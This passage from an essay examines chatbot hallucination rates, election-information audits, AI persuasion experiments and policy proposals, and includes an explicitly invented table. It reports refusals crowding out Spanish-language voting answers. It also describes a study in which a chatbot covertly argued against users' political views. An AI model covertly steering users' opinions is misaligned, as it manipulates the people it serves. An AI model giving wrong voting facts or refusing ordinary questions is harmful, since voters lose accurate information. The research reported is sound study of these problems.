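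A low rate doesn't make a model useful, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard is 1%, from a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The highest share of right answers has also risen, from 39% in the 2025 paper to 67% on the leaderboard, although the company has revised the test in the meantime.

Other tests give very different figures. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% the same afternoon. A figure like this means little unless we know which questions the model had to answer and what counted as a hallucination.

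Questions about voting are closer to everyday use. The American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services before the November 2026 midterm elections, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics, such as registration deadlines, were outdated or inaccurate, according to the group's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). A better guide to harm is the smaller share, 5.9%, that contained a mistake that could mislead a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline.

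Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers collected some of the answers through its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had compared these answers with those from the website and found them similar.

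Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports error rates "as high as 48 percent" from a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides. That is the highest rate in the review, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the typical guide is.

### An illustration

The table shows what might happen when people ask a chatbot a million questions. It is an invented example with these assumptions:

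- People would be right on their own equally often whether the chatbot is right or wrong.
- People who would have been right adopt a wrong answer 40% of the time.
- People who would have been wrong adopt a right answer 80% of the time.

The 40% is close to the share of confident students in Jones and colleagues' third experiment who gave up a correct answer after a conversation, but the 80% is a guess.

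| Right without the chatbot | Right answers lost, chatbot wrong on 10% | Right answers gained, chatbot wrong on 10% | Net change, chatbot wrong on 10% | Net change, chatbot wrong on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 360,000 | +340,000 | +220,000 |
| 80% | 32,000 | 144,000 | +112,000 | +16,000 |
| 95% | 38,000 | 36,000 | −2,000 | −86,000 |
| 99% | 39,600 | 7,200 | −32,400 | −113,200 |

In the first row, the chatbot gives 100,000 wrong answers. Half of them go to people who would have been right, and 40% of those people adopt the error, so 20,000 right answers are lost. The chatbot also gives 900,000 right answers. Half go to people who would have been wrong, and 80% of those people accept the correction, so 360,000 right answers are gained.

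People who know little about their questions gain far more correct answers from a chatbot than they lose. But people who would have been right 95% of the time have few mistakes for it to correct, and its errors can mislead them on questions they would have answered correctly. So they roughly break even when the chatbot is wrong on 10% of questions, and end up with far fewer correct answers when it is wrong on 30%.

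The result for these knowledgeable people depends mostly on the 40% figure, which is probably too high for ordinary mistakes. If the figure were instead 17%, as it was for the bare hints in the same experiment, people in the 95% row would lose about 16,000 right answers and gain 36,000 when the chatbot is wrong on 10% of questions.

The example leaves out several things. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for chatbots too, so people would have fewer right answers to lose. People who already know an answer may also ask less often. The table gives every answer equal weight, although a wrong voter registration deadline can keep someone from voting and a wrong detail about a film usually does no harm. It also counts only answers, so it leaves out doubt, false memories and errors that a whole group shares.

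### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

The best evidence on how laboratory effects carry over to ordinary use comes from politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

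Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Their conclusion seems right for propaganda. The effect might be small because the policy rarely came up, because people weren't persuaded when it did, or both.

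The experiment is less reassuring about factual mistakes. Someone who asks a chatbot when voter registration closes will probably read the reply, including any error in it. The experiment also concerned opinions about one policy, and people can hold such opinions for many reasons, so we can't use its 1-point effect to estimate how often people adopt a wrong date.

### Alarm and reassurance

People worried about epistemic security can point to how persuasive AI has become. In the contests with expert persuaders described earlier, the AI systems moved people's views about 5 points more than the experts did, according to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026). Conversation seems to be part of the reason. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking about British political issues was more persuasive than reading a message the AI had written, by 41%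 with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

If these effects are real, the harm is limited today mainly because few people have such conversations, and this could change. Search engines already show AI answers to people who didn't ask for them. A single company can also change the answers its model gives everyone who uses it, which no newspaper or teacher could do on the same scale.

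However, Tadepalli argues there is no evidence of AI persuasion on this scale outside experiments, even though any campaign or intelligence agency could use these models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader*, also thinks this ability may be hard to turn into real influence. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a small shift in opinion would be difficult to detect in an election or trace to a chatbot.

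Most answers are right, which is the stronger reason for optimism. Innovating for the Public Good found a clear factual error in 5.1% of all answers to its questions about the midterms. Costello and colleagues note that other researchers found few falsehoods in what AI systems told people in persuasion experiments, and cite a review that reached a similar conclusion about prominent scientific issues. People who ask about such issues often know little, which puts them near the top of the table above. The alternatives to a chatbot, such as a friend's opinion or the first search result, are sometimes wrong too.

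I therefore expect current chatbots to leave people with more right answers overall, at least on well-documented subjects. I am much less sure about local or recent facts, and about people who were only checking something they already knew. An overall gain also doesn't guarantee epistemic security, because a million people can each be slightly better informed and still share one serious mistake that nobody around them can correct.

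### Proposals

Demos (2025) recommends that the British government make someone clearly responsible for epistemic security, strengthen regulation, support domestic media and protect elections from foreign influence. Supporting the media could matter a great deal, since chatbots depend on news outlets. In the midterm test, local and regional outlets supplied 17% of all the sources the AI services cited. None of the experiments on AI answers can show whether such policies work, but they are more informative about four narrower proposals.

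Developers could train models to decline when they don't know. The gap between 4% and 59% on the Artificial Analysis test shows that companies have a lot of control over how often their models guess. Jackson and colleagues note that most tests encourage guessing, because a guess might be right and a wrong answer scores no worse than declining. Their own index subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess has more than a 50% chance of being right.

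Declining to answer or expressing doubt also has drawbacks. In the midterm test, 32% of answers to Spanish-language voting questions were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A voter who gets no answer may not look elsewhere. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people believed two false headlines more when ChatGPT's replies expressed uncertainty about them. Statements of doubt did help people reject wrong medical answers, so declining is promising, but it needs testing on people as well as on models.

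Regular accuracy audits have better support. The midterm test found large differences between services that a voter could not have discovered alone, and Microsoft says it has since improved Copilot's election answers. Publishing the results could help users too. In the game-show experiment, people with a poor AI adviser recovered their accuracy once they learned how often it was right. But an audit's usefulness depends on which questions are chosen, and results from one day may soon be out of date. An audit that only checks facts would also miss slanted framing, which changed opinions in the experiment on history summaries.

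Telling people that a text comes from an AI seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not make messages about public policy any more or less persuasive, even though most people believed the labels. Someone using a chatbot already knows that it is an AI, so a label would add nothing. It would be more useful to tell them the chatbot's error rate on the kind of question they are asking.

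The last proposal is to teach people to use AI differently, for example by answering a question themselves before reading the AI's answer. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) is encouraging evidence that teaching can help. But the paper is about politics rather than factual questions, and resisting persuasion is only useful if people still accept good arguments.

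One sensible reason to answer a question before consulting a chatbot is that it gives people a record of what they thought. They can then notice when the chatbot's answer differs from theirs, and can't later tell themselves they knew its answer all along. Yet the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments always answered first, and many still gave up correct answers. The experiments had no group that saw the advice before answering, so we can't tell whether that order would have misled even more people. A school could find out fairly cheaply by having half of its pupils write down an answer before they open the chatbot, then testing everyone a week later.
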